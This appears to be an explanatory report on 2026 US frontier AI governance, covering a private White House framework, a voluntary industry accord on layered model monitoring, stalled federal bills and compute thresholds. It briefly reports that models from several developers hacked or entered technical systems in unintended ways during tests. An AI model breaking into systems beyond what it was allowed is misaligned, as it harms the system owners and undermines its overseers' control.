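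The administration decided not to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together its contents from reports and sources. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The Center for American Progress instead describes covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is nearly the wording that companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

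The competing definitions would cover different models. Suppose Alder's closed model, Heron, can hack computers as well as last year's best model, and a rival developer, Birch, publishes the weights of a model that matches today's best in both hacking and general ability. Suppose also that the NSA set its classified threshold at the level of last year's best model.

| Definition | Heron | Birch's open model |
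|---|---|---|
| The June order, with this threshold | Covered | Covered |
| The framework as Nolan's sources describe it | Not covered, because it is no longer state-of-the-art | Not covered, because it is open |
| The Center for American Progress's description | Not covered | Covered |

Excluding open models spares their developers a review of up to 30 days, but it also exempts the Chinese open models that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most. Some developers of open models think the exclusion could hurt them, because customers may prefer a closed model that the government has approved. Smaller firms also complained that they had been left out of the discussions. A framework can therefore influence the market even if nobody designed it to, and this one's secrecy makes it hard to find out whether anyone did.

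Critics with different views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), groups that want stronger AI rules asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it to write a law.

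### The Accord and the stalled bills

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page text. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the results.

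These duties apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models and do not increase when a model reaches a particular capability. The Accord is also not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The Accord seems to be a response to incidents more than to announced capabilities. It calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects this language to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had done so during tests. These disclosures therefore probably helped shape the text, but as evidence of failures rather than of crossed thresholds.

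The Accord matches some of what leading developers had asked for, such as outside checks on their models. This is weak evidence of their influence, because companies sign a voluntary agreement only if they can accept its terms. The Accord's lack of a single body with power to restrict dangerous models is more informative, because Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all proposed one that summer. On that point, three of the largest developers had asked for more regulation than the president would accept.

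Congress produced more detailed thresholds but did not pass a law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft used the same revenue threshold and harm figures as the state laws. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress could have copied all these figures from the states, so their appearance in the draft adds no evidence that developers chose them.

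The evidence on preemption is somewhat stronger, because large developers had openly sought a single national standard. But safety groups opposed this part of the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws, and its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the current minimum into a federal maximum. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but it had not reached the House floor by mid-September, so companies evidently lacked the influence to get a national standard passed by then.

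### What developers did because of a threshold

Some documents that developers publish, including Anthropic's compliance document for SB 53 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, exist because of a legal threshold. SB 53's influence on the underlying safety work is less clear, because twelve developers had safety frameworks before it took effect. The law made it harder for these companies to abandon a practice that most of them had begun voluntarily.

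Nobody has yet had to register under the New York or Illinois law, since neither has taken effect. Incident reports are also difficult to attribute to a threshold. California's rule on loss of control applies only when someone is killed or injured, so it probably did not require Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to disclose their models' break-ins. The companies may have disclosed them to warn others, or because they expected the affected organisations to go public anyway. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers still list getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's unfinished tasks.

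There is better evidence that companies' own thresholds changed their conduct. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT agent, both following commitments they had already published. The companies might have added filters anyway, but the commitments made it harder to release the models without them.

The most disruptive changes of 2026 did not depend on a published threshold. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of a letter with no explanation, and most of OpenAI's customers waited for GPT-5.6 because officials asked the company to hold it back. So a government can change a developer's conduct without first setting a threshold, but other developers can learn little from these cases about how to avoid the same treatment.

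No public evidence shows that a developer deliberately kept a model below a legal threshold. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, but Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. Economists usually look for avoidance by counting cases just below a threshold. Suppose 40 models used between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 operations, a range of four doublings. If the law did not affect how developers trained models, about ten models might fall in each doubling. If 16 fell in the doubling just below 10^26 and only four in the one just above, some developers would probably have cut their training runs short to avoid the law.

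Outsiders cannot carry out this test because developers rarely publish their training compute. The little they have disclosed suggests that Anthropic was not limiting compute to avoid the law. McCandlish said that many of the models had used considerably less than 10^26 operations, whereas a company trying to avoid the law would stop just below that threshold to give up as little compute as possible. Anthropic had also proposed a federal threshold of 10^25, which would remove much of the advantage of staying below the state threshold.
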